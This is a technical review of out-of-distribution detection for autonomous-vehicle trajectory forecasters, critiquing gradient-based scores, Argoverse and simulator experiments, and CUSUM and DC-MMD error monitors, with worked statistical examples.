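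*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test these explanations. The researchers divided about 45,000 scenes from a single source, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, so that familiar and unfamiliar scenes have the same format and recording quality. For one of their three tests, they turned each road map into a graph, grouped similar graphs, and held out the most distinctive groups. The minimum average displacement error of four forecasters rose by 10% to 26% on the held-out roads, but changed by about 1% when the researchers split the scenes at random.

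Many of the held-out roads are long and straight with few junctions, which makes them simpler than the training roads. A detector that responds to complexity rather than unfamiliarity would tend to give these roads low scores. Navarro and colleagues cite the gradient score but don't test it. If the gradient score flagged these roads as unfamiliar, neither scene complexity nor a difference in sensors between cities would easily explain the result.

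## Tests on withheld manoeuvres and simulated collisions

The new cities in the Shifts test differ from Moscow in many ways, so we can't tell from the result which differences affect the gradient score. De Vita and colleagues also ran tests in which they chose the difference. On Argoverse, they removed one kind of manoeuvre from the training data and treated it as unfamiliar in the test. In a driving simulator, they trained the detector on safe driving and tested whether its score was higher shortly before a crash.

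### How the tests define a turn

In three tests on Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues withheld right turns, left turns or high speeds, each time training a new HiVT forecaster and a new past-forecasting decoder on the remaining tracks. HiVT rotates each scene to match the car's current heading, as Zhou and colleagues describe, so a left turn gives the same input whether the car starts out heading north or east. Rotation cannot make a left turn match a right turn, because the two are mirror images.

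A track consists of positions $P_1, \dots, P_N$, and $(u_i, w_i)$ is the step from $P_i$ to the next position. De Vita and colleagues measure turning by the cross product of successive steps, added up along the track:

$$\phi_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N-2} \left( u_i\, w_{i+1} - w_i\, u_{i+1} \right)$$

If a car moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0.1), its steps are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and their cross product is 0.1. Positive values mean a left turn and negative values a right turn.

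As printed, one rule removes every track with a sum below 1 from the training data, and the other removes every track with a sum above −1. Both are labelled as right turns, but the second must be meant for left turns. Both rules also remove straight tracks, whose sums are near zero, leaving only strong left turns for training in one test and only strong right turns in the other.

On a steady bend, the sum is roughly $s^2\theta$, where $s$ is the step length in metres and $\theta$ is the total change of heading in radians. The examples below use this approximation and are not from the paper.

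| Track | Sum | Training data without right turns | Training data without left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, any speed | 0 | Removed | Removed |
| 90° left turn at 5 m/s | 0.4 | Removed | Removed |
| 90° left turn at 10 m/s | 1.6 | Kept | Removed |
| 20° left bend at 20 m/s | 1.4 | Kept | Removed |
| 90° right turn at 10 m/s | −1.6 | Removed | Kept |

Because the sum grows with the square of the speed, a slow left turn at a junction counts as unfamiliar in the test for right turns, while a gentle bend on a fast road counts as a strong left turn. Noise also affects the sum. At 20 metres per second, a straight track gets a sum of 1 if its last position is half a metre too far to the left.

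The thresholds could be a misprint for rules that remove only sums below −1 or above 1, which would leave straight driving in the training data. But two remarks in the paper support the printed version. De Vita and colleagues wanted the model to learn a strong directional bias, and they mention removing a large portion of the tracks. Turns alone are not a large portion, because Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022) found in *MEAT* that Argoverse consists almost entirely of straight driving.

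De Vita and colleagues cite *MEAT* for how they classify manoeuvres, whereas Schmidt and colleagues match each track to a sequence of lanes on the map and read the turn from the lanes' labels, without using the car's speed. The different methods may explain why the two groups disagree about the data. Schmidt and colleagues assume that Argoverse contains more left turns than right, while De Vita and colleagues found a skew towards right turns.

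The sum also seems to cover all five seconds of a track, since $N$ elsewhere in the paper stands for the last future time step. A track would then count as a turn even if the car drove straight for the two observed seconds and turned afterwards. The detector could recognise that scene only from indirect clues, such as the car slowing down or the lane it is in.

For the speed test, De Vita and colleagues calculated the speed at every step and removed each track whose highest speed exceeded the median speed in the training data. Half of the 205,942 training tracks remained if they used the median of the tracks' highest speeds, and fewer if they used the median of all speeds, because a track's highest speed is above its typical speed. A single step recorded 40 centimetres too long adds 4 metres per second to that step's speed, so noise can move a track across the threshold.

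### Results on the withheld manoeuvres

The baselines use three methods to detect unusual latent vectors. Kernel density estimation centres a small probability distribution on each training vector, adds these distributions together, and gives a high score where the total is low. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training vectors. An isolation forest splits the space at random and counts the splits needed to separate a vector from the rest. Unusual vectors usually need fewer splits.

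| Withheld from training | Density estimation | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

The gradient score's AUROC was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. De Vita and colleagues attribute the difference between right and left turns to the skew in the data. But that difference is only one point, and they report that the Argoverse results varied noticeably between runs, so it may just reflect that variation. They don't say how large the variation was or whether the figures are averages.

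For high speeds, simply using the highest observed speed as the score would probably beat 79.2%. The label depends on a track's highest speed over five seconds, and the detector receives two of those seconds, so any car that exceeds the threshold in that time is unfamiliar by definition. Still, the result suggests that HiVT's decoder responds to unfamiliar speeds, unlike the linear models in the earlier examples, which had no error at any constant speed.

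The turn tests lack a control for difficulty. When Schmidt and colleagues tested forecasters trained on all of Argoverse, LaneGCN had a minADE of 0.65 metres for straight driving, 0.83 for left turns and 0.90 for right turns. A score can therefore separate turns from straight driving only because turns are harder to forecast. De Vita and colleagues could check this by scoring the same test scenes with a detector trained on the full dataset. If its AUROC were also about 70%, withholding the turns would have made no difference.

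### Why unfamiliar scenes had smaller gradients

The gradients were larger in unfamiliar scenes on Shifts, as De Vita and colleagues expected, but often smaller on Argoverse. The team suspects that training failed to converge, since the loss was still high when training ended with so many tracks removed. This would also explain the variation between runs.

De Vita and colleagues could test this explanation by training on a random sample of Argoverse with as many tracks as the filtered set but with every manoeuvre included. Such an experiment is feasible, since Zhou and colleagues trained HiVT on as little as 5% of the data. If the loss stayed high with this sample too, the number of tracks would be the problem; otherwise, the missing manoeuvres would have to be part of the explanation.

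Another hypothesis is that the decoder was unsure about the withheld manoeuvres and predicted a wide spread, which makes gradients small. This effect could be stronger on Argoverse because HiVT's original decoder predicts Laplace distributions. De Vita and colleagues write that the new decoder has the same architecture as the forecaster's, although their equations use Gaussians. For one coordinate with predicted position $\mu$ and scale $b$, the Laplace loss and its slopes are

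$$\ell = \log(2b) + \frac{|x - \mu|}{b}, \qquad \left| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} \right| = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \log b} = 1 - \frac{|x - \mu|}{b}$$

The slope for the position depends only on the predicted scale, so an error of 10 metres gives the same slope as one of 10 centimetres. Only the slope for the scale reflects the size of the error.

Suppose the decoder predicts a scale of 0.25 metres for a familiar turn and misses by 0.25 metres. If the last layer passes its input on unchanged, the gradient has a length of 4.0. For an unfamiliar turn, the decoder predicts a scale of 2 metres and misses by 4 metres, and the gradient has a length of 1.1. The error is 16 times as large, but the gradient score is less than a third as high. The loss would have ranked the turns correctly, at 0.3 for the familiar one and 3.4 for the unfamiliar one. De Vita and colleagues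 don't report the predicted scales on Argoverse, so this remains a hypothesis.

The turn thresholds may also explain the reversal. If De Vita and colleagues applied them as printed, most of the "unfamiliar" test tracks were straight and all the familiar ones were strong turns. Straight tracks are usually easier to forecast, so their gradients could be smaller even though the decoder had never trained on them. This explanation would not apply to the speed test, where the withheld tracks were fast. De Vita and colleagues describe the reversal for Argoverse as a whole, so it is unclear whether it occurred in all three tests.

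### Why a score needs a known direction

Reversing a score's direction changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1 - a$. If unfamiliar scenes have smaller gradients and the AUROC is 28.7%, treating small gradients as the sign of an unfamiliar scene raises it to 71.3%. Anyone who picks the better direction after seeing the labels therefore always gets at least 50%.

De Vita and colleagues define a high gradient as the sign of an unfamiliar scene, yet they report AUROCs above 70% on Argoverse, where unfamiliar scenes often had lower gradients. They don't explain this apparent contradiction. They may have reversed the score for this dataset, or unfamiliar scenes may have had lower gradients only in some runs.

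Engineers who install the detector in a vehicle have to choose whether high or low scores trigger an alarm before they meet the unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width that give an AUROC of 71.3%, and the engineers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar scenes trigger an alarm. The detector would then catch about 20% of unfamiliar scenes if they chose the right direction, and less than 1% if they chose the wrong one. Triggering an alarm for both high and low scores would avoid the choice, but it would catch only about 12%.

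A few labelled examples of unfamiliar scenes would not be enough to decide whether larger or smaller gradients indicate unfamiliarity if the direction depends on the kind of shift. An engineer who set the direction using scenes from a new city, where gradients were larger, might miss unfamiliar manoeuvres. The direction can also depend on the loss, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests of GradNorm.

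Other researchers have also used labels in supposedly unsupervised detection. In the R-U-MAAD benchmark, where people drove abnormal manoeuvres with a keyboard, Wiederer and colleagues tuned the settings of the one-class SVMs on a random 20% of the labelled test data. They acknowledged that this gave those methods a small advantage.

R-U-MAAD would also be a more realistic test of the gradient score, because its anomalies are unusual in ordinary traffic, whereas an Argoverse turn is unfamiliar only because the researchers withheld it from training. The benchmark labels every time step, so researchers could see when the score rises during a manoeuvre. The three autoencoders left plenty of room for improvement, since at a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal time steps, they also flagged 76% to 78% of normal ones. De Vita and colleagues report no results on R-U-MAAD, although Wiederer and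 Belagiannis helped to create it.

### Collisions in the Highway simulator

Highway is an open-source simulator in which simple cars drive on a flat plane. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the simulator's documentation, lists ten driving tasks. De Vita and colleagues used three of them: joining a motorway from a slip road, driving through a roundabout, and crossing a junction without traffic lights.

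For each task, they used reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards and penalties, to train a program to drive one car. In describing the experiments, they say they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts how likely the program is to choose each action. In the abstract, they instead mention a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The abstract is probably wrong, because they also name PPO when reporting running times.

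The detector's training data were 10,000 collision-free episodes driven by the trained program. The detector learned to forecast the last five steps, or one second, of a track. De Vita and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before the impact.

| Task | Autoencoder | Masked autoencoder | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
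|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

The merge task was too easy to distinguish the methods. At the intersection, the gradient score was 28 points above the best baseline. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the standard error of the 96.1% is only about half a percentage point, and De Vita and colleagues report that the results were stable over repeated runs. The gradient was also higher before collisions, as expected.

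De Vita and colleagues set the direction of the baseline scores so that higher values indicated a collision, because earlier results had been inverted. Choosing the direction required labelled collisions. The choice can only have helped the baselines, so it doesn't explain the gradient score's lead.

In one example, a roundabout episode, the score peaked at step 26 and the car crashed four steps (0.8 seconds) later. A car travelling at 9 metres per second needs about 8 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 9 metres in one second, so a warning one second ahead would be just enough to avoid a stationary obstacle, provided the car braked at once.

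The simulator results don't show that the gradient itself is necessary. De Vita and colleagues plotted the inputs to the decoder's last layer for the roundabout with t-SNE, a method that arranges long lists of numbers on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Safe and collision episodes formed separate clusters, so measuring how far a new input lies from the safe cluster might work as well as using the gradient. De Vita and colleagues don't report testing this. Igoe and colleagues raised a similar objection for image classifiers.

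### Unfamiliar driving or imminent danger?

The moments before a crash are unfamiliar to the detector because it was trained only on safe episodes. Almost everything else is the same as in training, including the roads, the program driving the car and the rules for the other vehicles. The test therefore measures collision prediction in familiar surroundings more than detection of unfamiliar scenes.

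A useful baseline for collision prediction is the time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It requires no training, and it should often be short one second before an impact. De Vita and colleagues don't report how well this baseline performs. They also don't say when they scored the safe episodes. If they scored safe episodes as the car left the junction and collision episodes as it entered, the car's position or speed could have been enough to distinguish them.

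This matters at the intersection because the cars' routes vary little. By default, the controlled car in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* always starts on the same road, about 35 metres before the junction, and turns left. The driving program can only slow it down, speed it up or keep its current target speed, which can be 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. An episode lasts at most 13 seconds. De Vita and colleagues don't list their settings, so their version may have been more varied.

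The other cars follow fixed formulas. According to the Farama Foundation's *Behavior*, each car's acceleration depends on its speed $v$, its preferred speed $v_0$ and the distance $d$ to the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(D/d)^2, \qquad D = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the preferred gap, made up of a minimum distance $d_0$, a time gap $T$ and a term for the difference in speed $\Delta v$. The constants $a$ and $b$ are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. With the intersection's settings, the preferred gap is 19 metres for a car following another at 8 metres per second. The exponent $\delta$ can vary between 3.5 and 4.5 from car to car, so the simulated driving styles vary less than those of real people. A second formula allows a lane change if the car could then accelerate more without forcing the car behind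 it to brake too hard.

Some of the collisions may also come from a fault in the simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Intersection* warns that the other cars sometimes fail to avoid each other and block the junction. This happened because cars looked for neighbours only on their own segment of road and missed vehicles on connecting ones. The newest version of the task corrects this, but older versions keep the fault so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. De Vita and colleagues don't say which version they used.

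The simulator could provide a better test of unfamiliarity. It includes ready-made aggressive and defensive drivers, so researchers could train the detector on episodes with ordinary drivers and test it on collision-free episodes with aggressive ones. A detector of unfamiliar behaviour should give these episodes higher scores, while a detector of imminent collisions mostly should not. Researchers could also test for unfamiliar surroundings by training the detector on one road layout and testing it on collision-free episodes from another.

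The three tasks involve no pedestrians or cyclists, and the simulator can supply exact positions, but a real vehicle has to estimate them from its sensors. Exact positions probably favour the gradient score because they let the decoder learn very narrow forecasts. On a real road, a few centimetres of jitter in the estimated positions could then give ordinary traffic high scores. Adding realistic tracking noise to the simulated positions would show how much of the 96.1% depends on perfect measurements.

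## Monitors that wait for the real outcome

A few seconds after a forecast, the vehicle can compare it with what the road users did. No human has to label anything, and *T4P* (2024) calls this the "auto-labeling nature" of trajectory prediction.

A single large error is weak evidence of an unfamiliar scene, since a driver in a familiar scene can also do something unlikely. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) therefore monitors the sequence of errors for a lasting change.

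### The cumulative-sum test

Their monitor uses the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error of the forecast made at step $t$, for example its average displacement error. Let $f$ be the probability density of errors in familiar scenes and $g$ their density in unfamiliar ones. The test starts at $W_0 = 0$ and computes

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\ W_{t-1} + \log \frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

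The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The logarithm is positive for errors more typical of unfamiliar scenes and negative for the rest, so the sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Never letting the sum fall below zero prevents a long stretch of good forecasts from delaying a later alarm.

Suppose familiar errors follow a bell curve around 1 metre, unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2 metres, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The logarithm is then $4(\epsilon_t - 1.5)$. With a threshold of 5 and a change at step 4, a run could go like this:

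| Step | Error | Log-ratio | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 m | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 m | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 m | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 m | 3.2 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The mildly high error at step 2 has no lasting effect because the next error is ordinary. The error at step 4 isn't enough for an alarm either, but the one at step 5 adds to it.

Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm, here one step. Researchers usually report the average delay for the worst-case change time and the worst-case errors before the change. Mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps until an alarm when no change happens. A lower threshold shortens both the delay and the time to false alarm.

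According to the theory that Guo and colleagues cite, a threshold of $b$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $e^b$ steps, while the delay grows roughly as $b$ divided by the average log-ratio after the change. That average is 2 in the example, so a threshold of 5 gives a delay of about 2.5 steps but guarantees a mean of only 148 steps between false alarms, or 15 seconds at ten forecasts a second. Raising the threshold to 10.5 increases the guaranteed mean to an hour and the delay to only about 5 steps.

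The guarantee assumes independent errors, but errors on a real drive are far from independent. The monitor checks two successive 25-step forecasts at 24 of the same moments. Large errors therefore come in runs, which can trigger false alarms more often than the formula allows.

### The first monitor for forecasts

Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets of recorded traffic: NGSIM from American motorways, ApolloScape from dense urban streets, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. They used GRIP++, which predicts a single trajectory per road user, and later added a second forecaster, FQA.

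They created OOD scenes by slightly altering a vehicle's recorded past, choosing changes that increased the forecast error as much as possible within physical limits. The true future stayed the same. On ApolloScape, the average displacement error of GRIP++ rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres.

In one run from Guo and colleagues' revised paper, the altered tracks began at step 490 and the sum crossed a threshold of 7 at step 504, 14 steps later. With thresholds set for equal times to false alarm, CUSUM's average delay on ApolloScape was 3 steps when it used Gaussian mixtures for both $f$ and $g$, and 8 when it used a single Gaussian for each. The average delay was 15 steps for comparing each error with a moving average and 50 for a chi-square test.

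The best of these results required knowing the error distribution in unfamiliar scenes. A vehicle can't know this in advance, so Guo and colleagues also proposed a version that replaces $g(\epsilon)$ with $f(\epsilon - \kappa)$, the error density for familiar scenes shifted up by a chosen amount $\kappa$. They proved that this version is asymptotically optimal for the worst case when errors increase by at least $\kappa$.

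Choosing too large a $\kappa$ can make the monitor useless. If familiar errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and then increase by $\eta$, the average step of the sum is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2}\left(\eta - \frac{\kappa}{2}\right)$$

The average step is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice the real increase. In Guo and colleagues' example, the real increase was 2.5, and the monitor worked with $\kappa = 1$. It failed with $\kappa = 5$, for which the formula gives an average step of zero, and with $\kappa = 10$, for which the average step is negative.

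### Errors with two regimes

Forecast errors also vary in familiar driving. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su give the example of a drive from a busy city centre to an airport. Errors are high among pedestrians and stop-and-go traffic, then fall on the motorway, so a threshold that suits one part of the drive doesn't suit the other.

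Two overlapping bell curves described the logarithm of the errors well, one for a low-error regime and one for a high-error regime. The high-error regime accounted for 6% of errors with GRIP++ on NGSIM and 42% with FQA on ApolloScape. Regime changes couldn't be detected from the number of nearby road users or their speeds.

Their monitor, Mode-Aware CUSUM, infers which of the two regimes each new error $\epsilon_t$ came from by picking the regime $m$ with the larger $\pi_m f_m(\epsilon_t)$, where $\pi_m$ is the regime's share and $f_m$ is its error density. It then compares the error with that regime's density instead of the overall density and adjusts the alarm threshold to the recent spread of errors in that regime.

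In simulated sequences where regimes tended to persist, the average delay fell from 18.7 steps with a single error distribution to 11.2. Where the regime never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. The monitor took 12.4 steps when the distribution of unfamiliar errors was unknown and 8.2 when it was known.

The drawback is that Mode-Aware CUSUM may treat unfamiliar scenes as ordinary difficult ones. With GRIP++ on ApolloScape, the high-error regime had a 22.5% share. For a clearly high error, the overall density is then about $0.225 f_1$, so using $f_1$ instead lowers each step of the sum by $\log(1/0.225)$, or about 1.5. This prevents false alarms in a long traffic jam, but it also removes evidence when an unfamiliar scene produces errors of the same size.

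### Comparing blocks of errors with DC-MMD

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* introduces Guo and Su's next monitor, which also takes account of the order of errors. Fifty errors that alternate between 0.5 and 2 metres have the same average and spread as 25 errors of 0.5 metres followed by 25 of 2 metres. Pairs of consecutive errors distinguish the two sequences, because every pair in the first contains a small and a large error, but only one pair in the second does.

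Guo and Su call the monitor DC-MMD, short for Dynamic CuSum Maximum Mean Discrepancy. It divides the errors into blocks of 50 and forms the pairs $x_t = (\epsilon_{t-1}, \epsilon_t)$. It then measures how far the pairs in a block differ from a reference set of pairs from familiar driving:

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random pairs from the block, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random pairs from the reference. The function $k$ measures similarity: it is close to 1 when two pairs of errors are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. $D$ is zero if the block and the reference have the same distribution. The monitor adds up these differences much as CUSUM does:

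$$W_j = \max(0,\ W_{j-1} + D_j - \zeta)$$

The offset $\zeta$ allows for the small differences that even familiar blocks show. Guo and Su set it to 0.05, the average difference for familiar blocks, and state that this makes the sum drift downwards in normal operation. But subtracting the average leaves no drift in either direction, so the offset should be somewhat higher.

DC-MMD needs no model of the unfamiliar errors. It responds whether errors rise or fall, so a long stretch of unusually easy driving could trigger an alarm. Guo and Su estimate that the error regime has a 15% chance of switching at each step when cars follow each other on a motorway, and a 91% chance in areas full of pedestrians. If the reference mixes several kinds of road, a block from only one kind could differ from the reference even though that kind of road is familiar.

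### DC-MMD's results

The tests used the same three datasets. Guo and Su again altered the observed past, moving each position by at most 1 metre, and by half a metre on average. They kept speeds, accelerations and jerks within three standard deviations of the training average. These changes raised the average displacement error by 148%, from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The table gives the AUROC followed by the FPR95.

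| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 71% / 62% | 64% / 71% | 58% / 78% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 74% / 57% | 69% / 65% | 62% / 73% |
| CUSUM, single Gaussian | 82% / 44% | 76% / 52% | 69% / 61% |
| CUSUM, Gaussian mixture | 85% / 41% | 79% / 48% | 73% / 56% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 88% / 36% | 82% / 43% | 77% / 51% |
| DC-MMD | 93% / 24% | 89% / 31% | 84% / 39% |

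DC-MMD performed best on every dataset, and methods that accumulate evidence did better than those that score each error separately. But the latent Gaussian mixture in this table can't be the method Wiederer and colleagues designed, because theirs scores the encoder's latent vectors, and Guo and Su state that every method received only the sequence of forecast errors. The table therefore doesn't show how DC-MMD compares with Wiederer and colleagues' method.

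The figures also vary between papers. Mode-Aware CUSUM had an AUROC of 93% with GRIP++ in its own paper, but 77% to 88% in this one. GRIP++ had an average displacement error of 4.35 metres on unaltered NGSIM scenes in the first monitor's paper, but 0.73 metres in this one.

DC-MMD was also robust to occasional extreme errors. When Guo and Su replaced bell-curve errors with a distribution that produces more extreme values, DC-MMD's delay rose by 18%, compared with 52% for CUSUM with a single Gaussian. When the unfamiliar distribution was unknown, the simpler CUSUM with a shifted density was about as fast, with a delay of 16.4 steps compared with 16.7 for DC-MMD.

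These delays are hard to interpret. A monitor that checks only at the end of each block of 50 can't have a worst-case delay of 17 steps. Guo and Su mention sliding windows in a note on computing cost, so their program may have updated the sum at every step. They also give the mean time to false alarm in most of these tests as "≈ 2", without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in their Mode-Aware CUSUM paper, the monitor raised a false alarm about every 100 steps on average, or every ten seconds at ten forecasts a second.

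### Can these AUROCs be compared with the gradient score's?

DC-MMD's 84% to 93% and the gradient score's 71% on Shifts don't show that DC-MMD is the better detector, because DC-MMD uses the true outcomes of many forecasts, while the gradient score uses one observed past. Combining several observations can raise an AUROC considerably. For example, if the gradient scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, averaging five independent scores would raise the AUROC from 71% to 89%.

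The tests also favour monitors of forecast error, because the researchers altered the tracks in ways that greatly increase that error. New cities increase it much less, and on Shifts the average displacement error of HiVT* rose by only about 20%. For bell curves of equal width, CUSUM's delay is inversely proportional to the square of the increase, so an increase of 20% instead of 148% would make the delay about 55 times as long, other things being equal.

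A monitor of forecast error would also raise no alarm in a new city where the forecasts remain accurate. This is a missed detection only if the aim is to recognise unfamiliar scenes rather than failing forecasts. However, such a monitor can detect concept shift, which may not be visible in the observed past.

Guo and Su altered the observed past, which the reconstruction and gradient scores also use, so researchers could easily compare all the methods on the same altered tracks. Jiao and colleagues had already tested their autoencoder on similarly altered tracks.

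### How late the evidence arrives

An average displacement error covers the whole forecast, so the vehicle can't compute it until the forecast period ends. The table shows how long this takes if the monitor uses every frame, and how far a car travels in that time at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Dataset | Steps forecast | Wait for the full error | Distance travelled | Time to collect 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
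| NGSIM | 25 at 10 per second | 2.5 s | 35 m | 5 s |
| ApolloScape | 6 at 2 per second | 3 s | 42 m | 25 s |
| nuScenes | 12 at 2 per second | 6 s | 83 m | 25 s |

Guo and Su assume the monitor can observe errors "as true trajectories are revealed", but their algorithm receives the error of the forecast made at step $t$ at that same step, and they count the detection delay from there. The reported delays therefore leave out the wait for the outcome. If the first monitor's 3 steps on ApolloScape are successive frames, the alarm comes 1.5 seconds after the first bad error becomes available, or 4.5 seconds after the forecast. The gradient score takes about 4 milliseconds once the observed past is complete.

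The wait matters less when drivers actually change their behaviour at some moment. On nuScenes, a six-second forecast made five seconds before the change can be checked one second after it, and two of its 12 positions reflect the new behaviour. The errors therefore start rising soon after the change, but gradually. In the published tests they rise abruptly because the researchers altered the inputs from one step to the next.

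The steps in these tests may not correspond to continuous driving. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds, which is enough for about 25 complete forecasts, so a block of 50 errors must combine errors from at least two scenes. In the original version of their paper, Guo and colleagues measured the time to a false alarm by shuffling the trajectories 10,000 times. Shuffling breaks up the runs of large errors that would cause false alarms on a real drive.

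On the road, a monitor cannot record some outcomes because the vehicle turns off or disappears behind a lorry before the forecast period ends. The published monitors follow one arbitrarily chosen vehicle at a time, so a working system would need a rule for switching to another.

A monitor could reduce the wait by measuring errors after half a second or one second as well as at the end of the forecast. Guo and Su warn that errors over short intervals may be small, but CUSUM depends on how much the errors increase relative to their usual spread, not on their absolute size. Their papers don't compare different intervals.

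Evidence that arrives late can still improve how the vehicle handles the next forecasts. *T4P* keeps training the forecaster during use, which a post hoc method does not do. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* instead estimates the area each road user could reach and adjusts how cautious that estimate is with a Bayesian filter, which updates probabilities as observations arrive.

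### Accumulating gradient scores

A gradient score could replace the forecast error in CUSUM, which would let the monitor combine evidence over time without waiting for the real outcome. Engineers would estimate the distribution of scores on familiar scenes and choose the smallest increase worth detecting, and the monitor would add up the log-ratios. No published work appears to have tested this. De Vita and colleagues plotted the score at every step in the simulator but compared each value with a fixed threshold.

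The bell-curve assumption gives a rough estimate of the delay. An AUROC of 71% corresponds to an average log-ratio of about 0.31 per score in unfamiliar scenes, so CUSUM with a threshold of 7 would need about 23 independent scores to raise an alarm. Successive scores on Shifts are far from independent, because observed pasts that start a fifth of a second apart share 24 of their 25 positions. Using one score every five seconds avoids the overlap but gives a delay of nearly two minutes, with at least an hour and a half between false alarms on average. Combining scores from several road users could shorten the delay.

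Even scores from separate windows may not be independent. For example, CUSUM could raise an alarm by adding up repeated high scores from a car waiting at a red light. Separate reference distributions for stationary and moving vehicles might prevent this, just as Mode-Aware CUSUM separates low and high errors.

To use CUSUM, engineers must also specify whether unfamiliar scenes have higher or lower scores, and for the gradient score this direction differed between datasets. They could run one test for increases and another for decreases. To keep the same guarantee against false alarms, they would need to raise each threshold by only $\log 2$, or about 0.7. DC-MMD's distance measure doesn't require them to specify a direction, so it could also be applied to gradient scores.

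The simulator would be the easiest place to start because the program already computes a score at every step. But its episodes are short and the Shifts scenes last only ten seconds, so measuring the time between false alarms would require long, continuous recordings of ordinary driving.

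## From a score to an alarm: false alarms, failed forecasts and danger

A vehicle can't act on a ranking of scenes, so engineers have to choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The AUROC doesn't measure how many of those alarms will be false. De Vita and colleagues draw a threshold in their simulator plots without explaining how they chose it, and they give no false-alarm rates for recorded driving. The rates calculated below are therefore illustrative and don't come from their paper.

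### What an AUROC of 71% could mean on the road

Suppose again that the scores of ID and OOD scenes follow bell curves of equal width. The distance $\Delta$ between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, then follows from the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.71) \approx 0.78$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and 71% is the gradient score's result on Shifts. A threshold that flags 5% of ID scenes lies 1.64 standard deviations above the ID centre and 0.86 above the OOD centre, so it catches only 19% of OOD scenes.

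If 1% of 10,000 scenes are OOD, the detector flags 19 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. About 4% of its 514 alarms are correct, and it misses 81 unfamiliar scenes.

| ID scenes flagged | OOD scenes caught | Correct alarms if 1% of scenes are OOD | Correct alarms if 27% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 69% |
| 5% | 19% | 4% | 59% |
| 22% | 50% | 2% | 46% |
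| 81% | 95% | 1% | 30% |

The last column uses the share of OOD scenes in the Shifts test. A detector can look usable on such a test set, yet nearly all its alarms can be false in traffic where unfamiliar scenes are rare. The 1% share is an assumption, and the true share depends on where the vehicle drives and what counts as unfamiliar.

Even if a detector caught every OOD scene, only 17% of its alarms would be correct if it also flagged 5% of ID scenes. To catch half of the OOD scenes and have half of its alarms be correct, it could flag only 0.5% of ID scenes, which requires an AUROC of about 97% under the same assumptions.

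The assumption of equal widths matters too. With an AUROC of 71%, the detector would catch 42% of OOD scenes at the 5% threshold if the OOD scores were spread twice as widely as the ID scores, but only 2% if they were spread half as widely. De Vita and colleagues could settle this by publishing their full ROC curve.

Scoring every road user separately raises the chance of a false alarm in each scene. If a familiar scene has 20 road users, and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

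### Why a threshold may not carry over

Engineers would normally set the threshold using recordings of familiar driving, for example at the level that 5% of dry Moscow scenes exceed. Elsewhere, ordinary scenes may have different scores because more cars are waiting at lights or the tracker is noisier. If ordinary scores increased by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 13%. If they fell by the same amount, it would drop to 2%, but the detector would probably miss more unfamiliar scenes.

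Shifts defines every scene in a new city as OOD. A car sent from Moscow to Tel Aviv would therefore raise an alarm in about a fifth of all scenes for as long as it stayed there. The operator already knows the city is new and needs to know which of its scenes are a problem.

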